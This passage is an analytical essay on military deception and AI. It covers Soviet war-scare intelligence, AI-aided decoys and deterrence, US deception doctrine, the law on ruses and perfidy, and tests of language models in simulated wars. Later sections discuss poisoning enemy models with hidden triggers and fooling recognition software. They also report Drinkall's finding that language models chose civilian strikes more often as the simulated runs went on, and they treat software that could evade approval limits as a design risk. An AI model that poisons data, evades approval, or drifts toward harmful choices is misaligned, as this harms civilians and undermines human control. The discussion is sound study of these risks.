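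The model also did not measure what American leaders intended. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it became strong enough, so a judgement about economic decline became a warning of war. The advisory board suspected that the score appealed to the Politburo because nearly all its senior members had trained as engineers.

It is unclear how much the score influenced them. The review includes a claim that the Soviet Union would attack within weeks of its score falling below 40, but censors blacked out the source. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had based plans on the model or that the armed forces had linked it to their own plans.

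### How the reports grew more alarming

RYAN also used people to look for signs of an attack. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the new American administration was preparing for nuclear war. KGB stations abroad received lists of things to watch, some of them very odd, including banks, post offices, slaughterhouses and the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings. *The War Scare That Wasn't*, a 2020 article by Miles based largely on East European archives, also lists full car parks at government buildings, blood drives and the evacuation of museums.

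From February 1983, stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. In London, none of the political officers working on RYAN believed that an American surprise attack was near, but they sent whatever they could find. They forwarded a newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise in a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". They also reported a local appeal for blood donors because it met one of the intelligence requirements, and in March 1984 Moscow praised that report as especially interesting.

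Reports usually went to Moscow without context or details of the source, so headquarters could not easily tell a newspaper story from a spy's information. The advisory board describes a cycle in which the leaders' worry produced more reports and the reports increased their worry, which could happen without anyone in London lying.

Long lists of indicators produce false warnings even when the reporting is honest. The final RYAN list, which the KGB and its allies settled only in 1986, had 292 items. If each item had a 1 per cent chance of looking suspicious for innocent reasons in any two-week period, and the items were independent, a station would find about three apparent signs of war per period on average, and would have nothing to report in only about 5 per cent of periods.

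### Able Archer

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. That year they tried new procedures, and in the script imaginary forces went from normal readiness to general alert. In its instructions for RYAN, Moscow had told KGB stations that nuclear consultations within NATO were probably one stage of immediate preparation for an attack. The exercise therefore imitated one of the signs they were looking for.

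The Soviet response was unusual. Aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, many more than in earlier years. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them, and air units in the region stopped other flying from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft available. Leonard Perroots, who ran intelligence for the American air force in Europe, saw the activity and advised against raising American readiness to match. The advisory board thought he and his colleagues had acted correctly but on instinct, because nobody had told them what the Soviet measures might mean.

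American intelligence had concluded in two 1984 estimates that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and it treated the talk of war mostly as propaganda. In one estimate, analysts raised the possibility that the Soviets were using alerts to condition Americans to be less sensitive to them. The analysts had good reason to suspect propaganda, since Moscow was campaigning against new American missiles in Europe, but this suspicion made it harder for them to recognise real fear.

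In June 1984 CIA director William Casey offered President Reagan a way to tell whether Soviet fear was real or a bluff, according to documents posted by the National Security Archive (2013), a research group in Washington. He told Reagan that the Soviet military measures required large sacrifices, whereas someone who is bluffing wants to give up little. The army had, for example, stopped lending trucks and soldiers for the harvest. The next day the analysts mainly responsible for the intelligence estimate suggested that Casey play down his memo. Reagan had already written in his diary that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat".

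The 1990 review supported Casey's view. It concluded that key Soviet leaders had genuinely feared an American attack and that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". Its findings on Able Archer itself were more cautious. It found little doubt that the exercise worried the Soviets, but described the depth of their concern as "difficult to gauge".

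Its most useful advice was that analysts should give each explanation a probability and also estimate the harm of wrongly rejecting it. If wrongly dismissing Soviet fear would have done 50 times as much harm as wrongly believing in it, the United States should have acted as if the fear were real once its probability passed 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. The analysts could therefore have thought propaganda by far the most likely explanation and still recommended a quieter exercise.

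### The case against a war scare

Miles argues that there was no serious scare, and names Mark Kramer, Gordon Barrass, Raymond Garthoff, Beatrice Heuser and Vojtech Mastny among the historians who also doubt the story of a near miss. The link between RYAN and Able Archer rests mainly on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British. He recalled an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November, but nobody has found it in the open archives.

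Those archives contain calm assessments of the exercise. An East German military report described its script in advance and said the nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's view of the international situation. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign of preparations for war. The Politburo discussed domestic business at its next meeting, on 15 November. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, later said the matter had never come before it. According to Miles, the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons. Leaders who feared a hidden attack would hardly have relaxed then. The 1990 review says only that the alert had ended by 11 November.

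Miles also disputes RYAN's importance. A month before Able Archer, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence told his East German colleagues that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". His statement seems to contradict the review's account of a model in use since 1979, but the two accounts may describe different parts of the programme. A model of the balance of power could have been running while the system for spotting an attack was still being developed.

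The doubters have the better evidence about the Politburo. It isn't conclusive, because the KGB's archives are mostly closed, Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was ruling from his sickbed, and retired officials may not want to admit that they panicked. The military measures were real, but commanders may have ordered them as a precaution or a show of readiness. Most likely, Soviet leaders feared falling behind and becoming vulnerable, and few if any expected an attack that week. The best-documented cases of inflated reporting from London date from 1984, so they cannot have contributed to the November 1983 alert.

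American deception probably added to Soviet fears but did not create them. In the autumn of 1981 a fleet of 83 allied ships sailed towards Soviet waters using radio silence, jamming and false radar signals, and evaded a satellite the Soviets launched to find it. Fischer suggests that such operations helped prompt RYAN. But Andropov announced the programme in May 1981, before the fleet sailed, and he had spoken gloomily of American plans for nuclear superiority in February 1980, a year before the probes began.

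### A learned warning model

A modern state could build a similar system with machine learning. Software, rather than experts, would set the weights by fitting its predictions to past events. It could process satellite images and radio traffic directly, bypassing officers who send alarming reports to please headquarters. With enough data, it would probably give little weight to blood drives, which do not predict war.

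It would still share RYAN's main weakness, the lack of examples. The developers would have to train it on substitutes such as conventional invasions, exercises and simulated attacks, and their choice of substitutes would build in assumptions, as RYAN's reliance on the Second World War did. Biased inputs would also remain a problem. If an intelligence service collects far more on a rival's military bases than on its diplomacy, the model's data will contain many more preparations than reassurances.

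The output would also look more objective than it is. A model might detect every attack and give a false alarm on only one day in 1,000. If the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, an alarm would mean that the chance that day is about one in 1,000. A leader who hears that the system is 99.9 per cent accurate may take the alarm to mean that an attack is almost certain.

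A learned model is more dangerous than RYAN in other ways. KGB officers and their allies could argue about each item on RYAN's list, and did so for years, but nobody can do that with a neural network's weights. RYAN's monthly reports left much more time for doubt than a model that updates every few seconds, and an enemy or a third party could feed such a model false data. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, also warn of "algorithmic monoculture". If commanders all depend on similar models, fewer people are left who might notice what the models miss. RYAN, by contrast, had many sceptics, including Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence and called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time".

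Soviet officers also overruled a warning system on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite network reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his view at once. Miles takes this as evidence that Soviet commanders did not expect an attack. The incident is also a reason to have people who know a warning system's faults check its alarms before they reach the leader.

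### Hidden missiles and stable deterrence

Edward Geist, who with Marjory Blumenthal proposed the "fog of war machine" described earlier, thinks that AI-aided deception could make nuclear war less likely. Lonergan (2025) summarises his argument in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Geist expects AI to help the side that hides its nuclear forces, which would leave an attacker unsure of escaping retaliation. Many strategists instead expect AI to find those forces so reliably that a state could hope to destroy them all in a first strike.

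A hypothetical example shows how this might work. A country has 100 nuclear missiles on mobile launchers, and its enemy has 200 warheads, each with a 90% chance of destroying its target. If the enemy can find every launcher, it can fire two warheads at each, and about one launcher survives. If the country adds 900 decoys that nobody can tell from launchers, about 20 of the 200 warheads are aimed at real launchers, and they destroy about 18. The enemy then faces about 82 missiles, so its losses after striking first, *F*, are nearly as large as if it had waited, and it has little reason to strike.

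The result depends on how good the decoys are. Suppose the enemy's software recognises 90 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 10 per cent of the decoys for launchers. The enemy then has only 180 targets, and about 18 missiles survive. That may be enough to deter an attack, but the hider cannot be sure how good the enemy's software is, and the tests of printed camouflage described earlier give little reason for confidence. In 2017 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Geist's argument requires a lasting advantage for the hider, because an attacker needs to find the missiles only once.

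The kind of deception the hider uses also matters. Ambiguity steadies deterrence because the attacker knows that he doesn't know where the missiles are. Misdirection could be disastrous, because an enemy who was wrongly confident that he had found every launcher might attack and suffer retaliation from the missiles he had missed. Exaggerating one's strength can also backfire. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted of missiles he did not have, and the United States responded by building many more of its own.

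The strongest objection to Geist is that software that produces false launchers could also fake signs that real launchers are preparing to fire. Even concealment meant only for protection can look threatening, because a state may also hide its missiles to prepare an attack. Lonergan observes that deterrence is more likely to fail when states lack information about each other, so better intelligence can help keep the peace. She adds that very fast or autonomous weapons make it harder to reassure an enemy, who may doubt that anyone could stop the weapons. Cronin, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, warns that AI might create misperceptions and so make war more likely.

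In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads U.S. Special Operations Command, warned a conference in Honolulu that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. He said this would affect operations and the country's ability to "generate that unity of effort" needed to deter an attack. He also said that his own staff had tricked him with AI fakes that outsiders probably could not have spotted. An American counter-intelligence official told the outlet that "every source of information will become increasingly suspect".

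The article's headline goes further than the remarks quoted in the article, which do not describe how AI fakes would lead to a large conflict. Bradley did describe allies and officials being unable to agree on what is happening, which could make a state slower to respond. A slower response might embolden an aggressor, but it might also prevent a hasty reaction to a false alarm.

The disagreement with Geist is therefore partly about which facts a deceiver hides. Uncertainty about where missiles are discourages a first strike by raising *F*, but uncertainty about whether anyone is about to launch them encourages one by raising *p*. Nuclear powers would be safest if they hid the locations of their missiles but made it as easy as possible to see that they were not preparing an attack. An army that uses the same AI tools for both kinds of deception will find it hard to convince an enemy that it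 is practising only one.

### Limiting the danger

Governments most often promise to keep people in control. In May 2026 Bradley told Breaking Defense (2026) that "machines can't be held accountable" and that the person who decides to use lethal force must be confident it will be lawful. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

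Lonergan writes that the United States and China have struggled to agree on what human control of AI-enabled weapons means. Their talks in 2026 have gone a little further in public. In September, after a summit, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released afterward. Neither government has explained what a person would have to do, or for how long, to count as involved.

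A person with a false picture can make the same mistake as a machine, so they need time to check it. The advisory board estimated that after confirming an attack, Soviet leaders would usually have had no more than ten minutes to decide on a response. Human control is much more useful if the person has evidence that the warning system did not produce. In November 1979, test data showing a huge Soviet missile attack got into the live displays at American command centres. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and established within minutes that there was no attack.

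A direct channel can provide such evidence. During the scare in 2008 Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, telephoned India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee. According to her memoirs, he replied by asking whether he would be away in his constituency if India was about to start a war. Impostors with cloned voices can target such a channel, so the two sides need to agree in advance on how each will prove its identity. They also need to avoid ever using it to deceive each other, because a single deception would make it useless in the next crisis.

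States can also make their exercises harder to mistake for an attack. The United States kept Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of Able Archer to signal that it was only a rehearsal. The 1990 review recommended reexamining how the country managed its exercises and intelligence collection. Advance notice also helps, although the Soviet Union and Egypt both showed how an attacker can exploit an announced exercise.

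Planners can rule out some deceptions entirely, most obviously false signs of a nuclear launch or alert, interference with the sensors that warn of one, and forged messages on emergency channels. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 is a precedent. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union promised that their ships and aircraft would not simulate attacks on each other over the high seas. Such promises depend on commanders taking them seriously. By Fischer's account, American fighters made a mock attack on Soviet aircraft that were refuelling in flight in 1981, while the agreement was in force.

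Clear limits on deception matter more when an AI system does the planning. If its developers score plans by how strongly the enemy reacts, a false nuclear alert will score highly. They could subtract points for the risk of escalation, but a large enough expected gain would outweigh any fixed penalty. A safer design removes forbidden deceptions from the options before the software compares them. For each remaining deception, the staff would still have to ask whether an enemy who believed it might attack first.

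## Who controls deception: military doctrine and the law of war

Few of the people who carried out Operation Fortitude in 1944 knew the whole plan. American commanders still run deceptions this way, under rules about who may approve one, who may know of it and whom it may mislead. The law of war also prohibits some lies, even against an enemy. Lawyers and staff officers wrote most of these rules for people who plan by hand and deceive other people. The rules fit less well when software shares information across a whole force, drafts plans in seconds and can itself be deceived.

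### Who approves a deception

The U.S. Army manual of 2019 divides deceptions into three categories.

| Category | Purpose | Who runs it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military deception | Make an enemy decision-maker act, in support of a campaign | Theatre commands and joint task forces | Set by joint policy |
| Tactical deception | Gain a local advantage over the enemy | Mostly divisions and smaller units | The headquarters two levels up |
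| Deception in support of operations security | Make real plans harder for foreign intelligence services to read | Any headquarters | The headquarters two levels up |

The first category uses "military deception" in a narrow sense. Army units may contribute to such a deception but may not run one alone.

A brigade that wants to fake an attack on a bridge needs approval from its corps, which can see conflicts the brigade cannot. The fake attack might send an enemy reserve into a neighbouring division, or draw attention to a sector the corps is trying to make look quiet. A convincing deception can also endanger the unit carrying it out. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a small unit that uses decoys to pose as a large force on a secondary route. If the enemy takes the threat seriously, he may attack first and overrun the unit.

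One cell in the headquarters therefore plans the deception and keeps a numbered schedule of every false event, even when many units carry them out. Its planners have to coordinate with officers who may know nothing about the plan. Otherwise, electronic warfare officers might jam the link that carries the false story to the enemy, and targeting officers might bomb the radar meant to detect the decoys. Planners also check that the deception does not contradict leaflets and broadcasts to enemy troops, which are usually truthful so that the audience will believe later ones.

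Secrecy makes this coordination harder. Deception planners work in a separate group with controlled access, and most people involved learn only their own part. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that this can confuse friendly forces when only a few senior officers know which actions are false.

Lawyers review every deception. Planners may not target, mislead or try to influence the U.S. government, Congress, the American public or the American news media. The Army manual also rules out intentionally misleading open-source publications, even though it defines channels to the enemy to include open sources and domestic news media. A planner therefore may not plant a false story in an American newspaper, even if he knows the enemy reads it. The rules are looser about unintended effects. A journalist might photograph a dummy tank and mislead readers, for example, and the lawyers' task is to "eliminate,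 minimize, or mitigate" that possibility.

Planting false web pages to mislead an enemy's language model would be hard to reconcile with this ban, because American readers and American models would find them too. In his article for the Lieber Institute, Conti proposes poisoning enemy data under the law on covert action instead. That law requires a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress, so the decision would move from a military commander to the White House, but the false data could still spread.

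### Which manuals are current

The public can see only part of this system. The Federation of American Scientists noted in 2019 that the Pentagon's instruction on deception is classified and that the 2017 joint manual has restricted distribution, although a copy is online. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart of current publications, still listed the manual in March 2025.

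The 2017 manual places deception planners in an "information operations" cell. According to DefenseScoop, the Joint Staff issued a new publication in September 2022 that moved away from that concept towards broader "operations in the information environment", but did not release it to the public. The 2017 manual's basic rules on approval and secrecy probably still apply, but some of its staff arrangements may be out of date.

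According to *Combined Arms Center releases new Army-specific military deception doctrine* (Marcec, 2019), the Army said it had long relied on joint doctrine because deception tactics were classified and needed high-level authority. However, it had published its own manual, FM 90-2, in 1988. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) treated the Army's 2019 deception manual as current in June 2026 and criticized it for covering only brigades and larger formations. The article argues that squads should use false observation posts, decoy obstacles and heated empty tents, but no doctrine defines deception at that level.

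The Marine Corps issued new deception doctrine in 2024, its first in a decade, and wants every Marine to know it. As quoted in *After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine* (2024), the doctrine defines deception as a deliberate distortion of reality that gives the deceiver an advantage. The Army's definition is stricter because it requires the enemy to act or hold back.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Operations Security and Deception* (AJP-3.10.2, 2020) combines two subjects that American doctrine treats separately. American commanders in a NATO operation should follow the alliance procedures that the United States has ratified. The British government withdrew its published copy of the manual on 1 April 2026 because it was no longer current. New America, a Washington think tank, considers the American and NATO planning principles useful but wants the doctrine updated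 for AI and other technologies. The American manuals of 2017 and 2019 predate the use of language models in headquarters, though the Army's tells planners to study the automated decision aids that an enemy's staff uses.

### When a force believes its own deception

The joint manual warns that a staff may mistake the products of its own deception for accurate information, and that its commander may then reach false conclusions. The staff is supposed to identify and isolate those products, which is difficult when software spreads every report across the force.

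Suppose a corps parks 60 inflatable tanks in a wood to suggest that an armoured brigade is waiting there. Another unit's drone films them, recognition software labels them as tanks, and they appear on the shared map. If the database shows no friendly unit in the wood, an analyst may take them for the enemy, and a gun crew may shell the soldiers tending the decoys. If the deception cell has entered the brigade as real, logistics software may send it fuel, and a division commander may count on it as his reserve.

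The cell could mark the 60 tanks as false in the system, so that the software leaves them out of fuel plans and counts of friendly strength. But more than 100,000 people use the Maven Smart System. If each person who can see the mark has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving it away before the deception ends, the chance of a leak is 0.2 per cent with 20 such people and 99.995 per cent with 100,000. A sensible staff would limit who can see the mark, but the software can still reveal it indirectly. A language model with access to the mark may leave the false brigade out of a summary, and a reader who sees its tanks on the map may wonder why.

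The cell could instead filter what the system shows, so that a few commanders see the true picture and everyone else sees the fake brigade as real. The filter would have to catch every new report from drones, satellites and allies, because one missed report could contradict the rest. Its rules would reveal the deceptions under way, so the cell would have to guard the rules as closely as the plan. Allied headquarters might not apply the filter, and explaining why they should would let more people into the secret. Commanders who see different pictures may also give conflicting orders.

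The last option is to leave the system's error uncorrected. This protects the secret best and may make the deception more convincing, because the rest of the force behaves as if the brigade exists, but it leads to bad decisions.

A staff can compare the expected casualties from marking the tanks with those from leaving the system in error, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a successful deception would prevent 200 casualties, and marking the tanks would raise the risk of exposure by 10 percentage points, for an expected loss of 20. If the false picture affects 30 minor decisions, and 1 per cent of them go wrong with 10 casualties each, the expected loss is only 3, and the staff should leave the system in error. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that a commander will call on the false brigade in an emergency and lose 300 soldiers when it fails to arrive, the expected loss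 is 30, and somebody should tell the commander.

The best arrangement is probably a mixture, in which most of the system works from the false information and a small separate program checks orders against the true list. The program would alert the deception cell when an order relied on something false, and the cell could then warn one officer. Too many warnings about the same wood would reveal the deception, so the cell would have to save them for decisions that matter.

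The false records also outlast the operation. If developers later train software on them, the army will have poisoned its own training data. American planners must write a plan for ending each deception, including rules on who may learn of it. The Joint Chiefs advise that it is usually better not to reveal a deception, even to friendly forces. Cleaning the records, however, would mean telling the people who maintain them.

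### What a machine may do alone

Under American doctrine the commander decides whether to use deception, approves its objective, story and plan, and decides when to end it. Software can still write drafts, since a draft deceives nobody and a person can discard it. But the software may produce far more drafts than lawyers can review.

Choosing among the drafts is harder to separate from approving one. If software ranks 300 plans and the commander reads only the first, the software has in effect rejected the other 299. Approval two levels up adds a second check, but that check isn't independent if the higher headquarters ranks plans with the same software.

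A machine that launched a deception on its own would bypass approval. But some deceptions happen too fast for a person to approve each one. For example, an aircraft's jammer may have to send false echoes to an enemy radar within a fraction of a second. In such cases people can approve the false signals in advance, along with the circumstances in which the jammer may send them. The same approach would suit a squad's decoys, since a squad with a drone overhead cannot wait for a decision from two levels up the chain of command.

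Software could follow the Army manual's rule for changing a deception operation once it is under way. Planners may alter the timing or sequence of individual events, so long as the basic flow of the operation stays the same. If a change affects the goal, the objective or the commander's guidance, the original approving authority must approve the revised plan. Planners must also refer to the commander any change that alters the chance of success or the degree of risk.

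A program that adapts continuously could defeat the purpose of this rule while complying with it. If it may move a false transmission by up to two hours without approval, twelve two-hour delays would make the transmission a day late, and the enemy reserve it was meant to hold in place may have left. The limit should therefore apply to the total change from the approved plan. A new channel should also need fresh approval, even if the story stays the same, because a program rewarded for spreading a false report might otherwise put it on news sites to spread it faster.

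Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, settles little of this. The January 2023 version applies to weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Defense One cites the directive as the rule that keeps people "decisively on top of the loop", but its wording does not require a person to approve each shot. The directive also requires tests against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures, which should include decoys.

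The directive exempts unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover a foam decoy drone or a program that writes a cover story. It also has no rule for a system that kills indirectly by sending false signals that cause the enemy to fire in the wrong place.

Chinese military writers also say people should keep authority. Defense One reports that they still treat a human in the loop as the baseline, with people acting as operators, safeguards and moral arbiters. In 2024 Lieutenant General He Lei, a former vice-president of the army's Academy of Military Sciences, urged tight limits on AI in war and insisted that life-and-death decisions stay with people. These statements concern killing and leave open who should launch a deception. Other Chinese analysts describe future combat as a contest between algorithms, in which each side scrambles the signals the other's software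 relies on. Much of this would happen too quickly for a person to approve each step. Public statements are also weak evidence of what either country's forces would do in a war.

### Ruses and perfidy

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, allows ruses and prohibits perfidy. Perfidy means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by leading him to believe that the law of war entitles him to protection, or obliges him to protect someone else, with the intent to betray that trust. The article's examples of perfidy include faking a surrender, an injury or civilian status. Its examples of lawful ruses are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation.

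The law of war lets a soldier lie about his strength, position and intentions, but not about whether the law protects someone. The Army's list of legitimate ruses includes using dummy guns, feigning retreats, using the enemy's passwords and giving false orders in the name of the enemy's commander. An AI imitation of an enemy general's voice that sends his tanks to the wrong valley would therefore normally be lawful. Using the imitation to announce a ceasefire in order to attack troops who stop fighting would be perfidy.

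The United States has not ratified the protocol. The American manuals define unlawful perfidy as killing or wounding by such means and leave out capture. They also ban some acts whether or not anyone is killed. Under the Army manual, soldiers may not fight in the enemy's uniform or use a flag of truce to gain time for a retreat or to bring up reinforcements. The manual permits enemy uniforms outside combat. The protocol is stricter and forbids using them to shield or assist any military operation.

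### False signals sent to machines

Russian foam drones that return a radar echo like an armed Shahed's are an ordinary ruse, because they imitate a weapon. So is a coating that makes a tank look like an army lorry on an infrared camera. A false "friend" code sent to an enemy air-defence system resembles a stolen password, so it would normally be lawful too. A missile launcher that copies the signature of a civilian bus to get close and attack is not an ordinary ruse, because it fakes civilian status.

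Sea warfare has older and looser rules. A warship may disguise itself as a merchant ship, but it may not attack while flying a false flag, and it may never pose as a hospital ship. The U.S. Naval Institute gives the example of a destroyer repainted in a container ship's colours to fool recognition software. Under these rules, that disguise could be lawful until the destroyer opened fire.

Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones, so developers have good reason to train armed drones to hold their fire when someone raises his hands. If a soldier raises his hands and then shoots down the drone that held its fire, he has not met the third element of Article 37, because he has not killed, injured or captured anyone. If the drone was protecting infantry and he uses the pause to kill them, he has met that element. A narrow reading might still excuse him, because the article refers to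 inviting an adversary's confidence and a drone has no confidence to invite.

The better reading is that the drone's commander trusts people who appear to surrender, and the software carries out his decision. The rule against faking surrender exists so that soldiers can safely spare those who give up. If fake surrenders work against drones, commanders will switch off the function that recognizes surrender, and people who really are surrendering will die. By the same reasoning, a printed pattern that makes software detect a surrendering soldier where a person would see nothing unusual should also count as faking a surrender, while a pattern that makes it detect a tree is camouflage. No court has decided such a case.

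The law on medical signals already covers signals read by machines. Under the protocol, medical aircraft may identify themselves by radio signals and radar codes as well as by a red cross, and armies may not misuse these signals, whether or not anyone dies. A drone that sent a medical aircraft's code to get past air defences would break that rule even if only a computer received it. If the drone then killed someone, the act would also be perfidy. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a digital emblem to mark protected computer systems, which would extend the same idea to software.

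### Sending the enemy's fire towards civilians

A ruse that fakes no protected status can still be unlawful if it breaks another rule, such as the duty to spare civilians. The British faced this problem in 1944, when Germany was firing V-1 flying bombs at London with little means of seeing where they landed. R. V. Jones noticed that the bombs tended to fall short of the centre, towards the south-east. He proposed that Britain's double agents report the locations of bombs that had overshot, but with the times of bombs that had fallen short. The Germans would conclude that they were aiming too far, and would either leave the real shortfall uncorrected or shorten their aim further.

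Fewer people lived in the areas further out, so a shorter range would save lives overall, but it would kill people who would otherwise have survived. Herbert Morrison, the home secretary, objected to choosing who would die. The deception went ahead anyway, and historians disagree about how much it changed.

In July 2026 Gary Corn, a law professor and former chief lawyer of U.S. Cyber Command, asked who is responsible when a deceived system hits civilians. In *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, he considers AI that generates false signals for enemy sensors and software. The signals might hide a force or make it seem to be somewhere else, possibly where civilians live. He notes that the problem is older than AI. On D-Day the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over inhabited parts of Normandy to draw German troops away from the beaches. AI makes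 similar choices more likely, because a machine can create false targets quickly and in many places.

One possible test is control. Under Rule 45 of the Oslo Manual, a statement by legal experts of how the law of war applies to new technology, someone who seizes control of an enemy weapon is responsible for its use, according to how much control he has and for how long. A hacker who takes over a drone and steers it into a hospital has committed the attack. If he only makes it miss his own troops, it is much harder to call the result his attack. If both sides are fighting for control when the drone crashes into a house, it may be impossible to assign responsibility.

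Corn thinks it is even harder to treat corrupting an enemy commander's decision as control. The commander still chose to fire, and the law requires him to verify his targets and take precautions. If responsibility passed to the deceiver, he could arguably be relieved of those duties. The Oslo Manual, however, offers a second ground for holding the deceiver responsible. The deceiver may have failed in his own general duty of precaution if the harm to civilians was foreseeable.

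There are good reasons to rely more on foreseeability than Corn does. The deceiver chooses the false location and may be the only person who knows that it is false. If the deception is good enough, an attacker could check every source and still be wrong. The deceiver can often protect civilians with little loss of effectiveness by moving a decoy from a village to an empty field. Suppose a decoy beside the village has a 90 per cent chance of drawing a missile, and a missile aimed there has a 30 per cent chance of killing ten villagers. The expected toll is 2.7 deaths. If a decoy in the field has an 80 per cent chance of drawing the missile, placing it beside the village instead raises the chance of success by only 10 percentage points.

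Foreseeability cannot be the whole test, though. Almost any decoy diverts fire, and in a crowded country some of it may land near civilians. If every foreseeable death counted against the deceiver, armies could hardly use decoys, and an attacker who fired carelessly would have an excuse. Each side should keep its own duties. The attacker must check the target, and the deceiver must place and time the deception to avoid needless harm.

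Criminal responsibility is easier to establish when the deceiver intended the deaths. Someone who taught an enemy's recognition model to look for red stars, then painted them on civilian vehicles to get the civilians killed, would be using the opposing army as his weapon. Under the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, a person can commit a crime through someone else who is not criminally responsible. An army that used the same trick only to make the enemy waste missiles would be harder to prosecute, although it could hardly claim that the deaths were unforeseeable.

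Conti applies similar principles to poisoned data. He advises planners to corrupt only systems tied to military targets, and to design any hidden trigger to work only in clearly defined military situations. He also warns that an enemy whose corrupted software kills civilians may blame the United States. Corn leaves open what precautions an army must take when the deceiving system is an AI agent that behaves unpredictably. If the agent chooses its own false locations, a commander cannot foresee the harm at each one, but he can forbid it in advance from placing them near homes.

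### Testing language models on the law

An army that lets a language model draft operations needs to know whether the model respects these limits. Drinkall (2025) tested something close to this in 90 simulated air wars, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each run, six copies of one model led invented countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Half the actions were strikes, five each on military targets, civilian targets and "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armies.

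| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Deliberately attacking civilian targets is clearly unlawful, so even the lowest rate would be unacceptable in a headquarters. But the models mostly avoided such strikes. Each run allowed up to 252 actions, and a program choosing at random would have made about 42 civilian strikes. Only the gap between Llama and Gemini in civilian strikes per run was statistically significant. Strikes on dual-use targets can be lawful, and the models did not differ significantly on these.

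Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three past attacks of the same kind. The number was 5 for a bridge, 86 for a refugee camp and 221 for a residential city. The average for the chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Testing a model with a single question at the start of a crisis would not reveal that rise. In another 2025 study, Mavi and colleagues gave models unlawful orders and measured how often they refused. Drinkall argues that refusing an obviously illegal order is not enough, because a model may still drift into harmful choices of its own over many turns.

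The list of actions may have encouraged violence, and the study had no human players for comparison. Newer models have replaced the three it tested, so the figures do not describe what a headquarters would use now. The list did not include faking a surrender or misusing a medical signal, so the study did not test whether a model would propose an unlawful deception.

A test of whether a model can tell lawful deception from unlawful deception could use pairs of plans that differ in one detail. In one plan, decoy guns draw the enemy's fire away from a real battery. In the other, troops approach the enemy in vehicles marked as ambulances and then attack. The score should depend on both accepting the first plan and rejecting the second, because a model that refused every deception would get a perfect score if the test counted only refusals.
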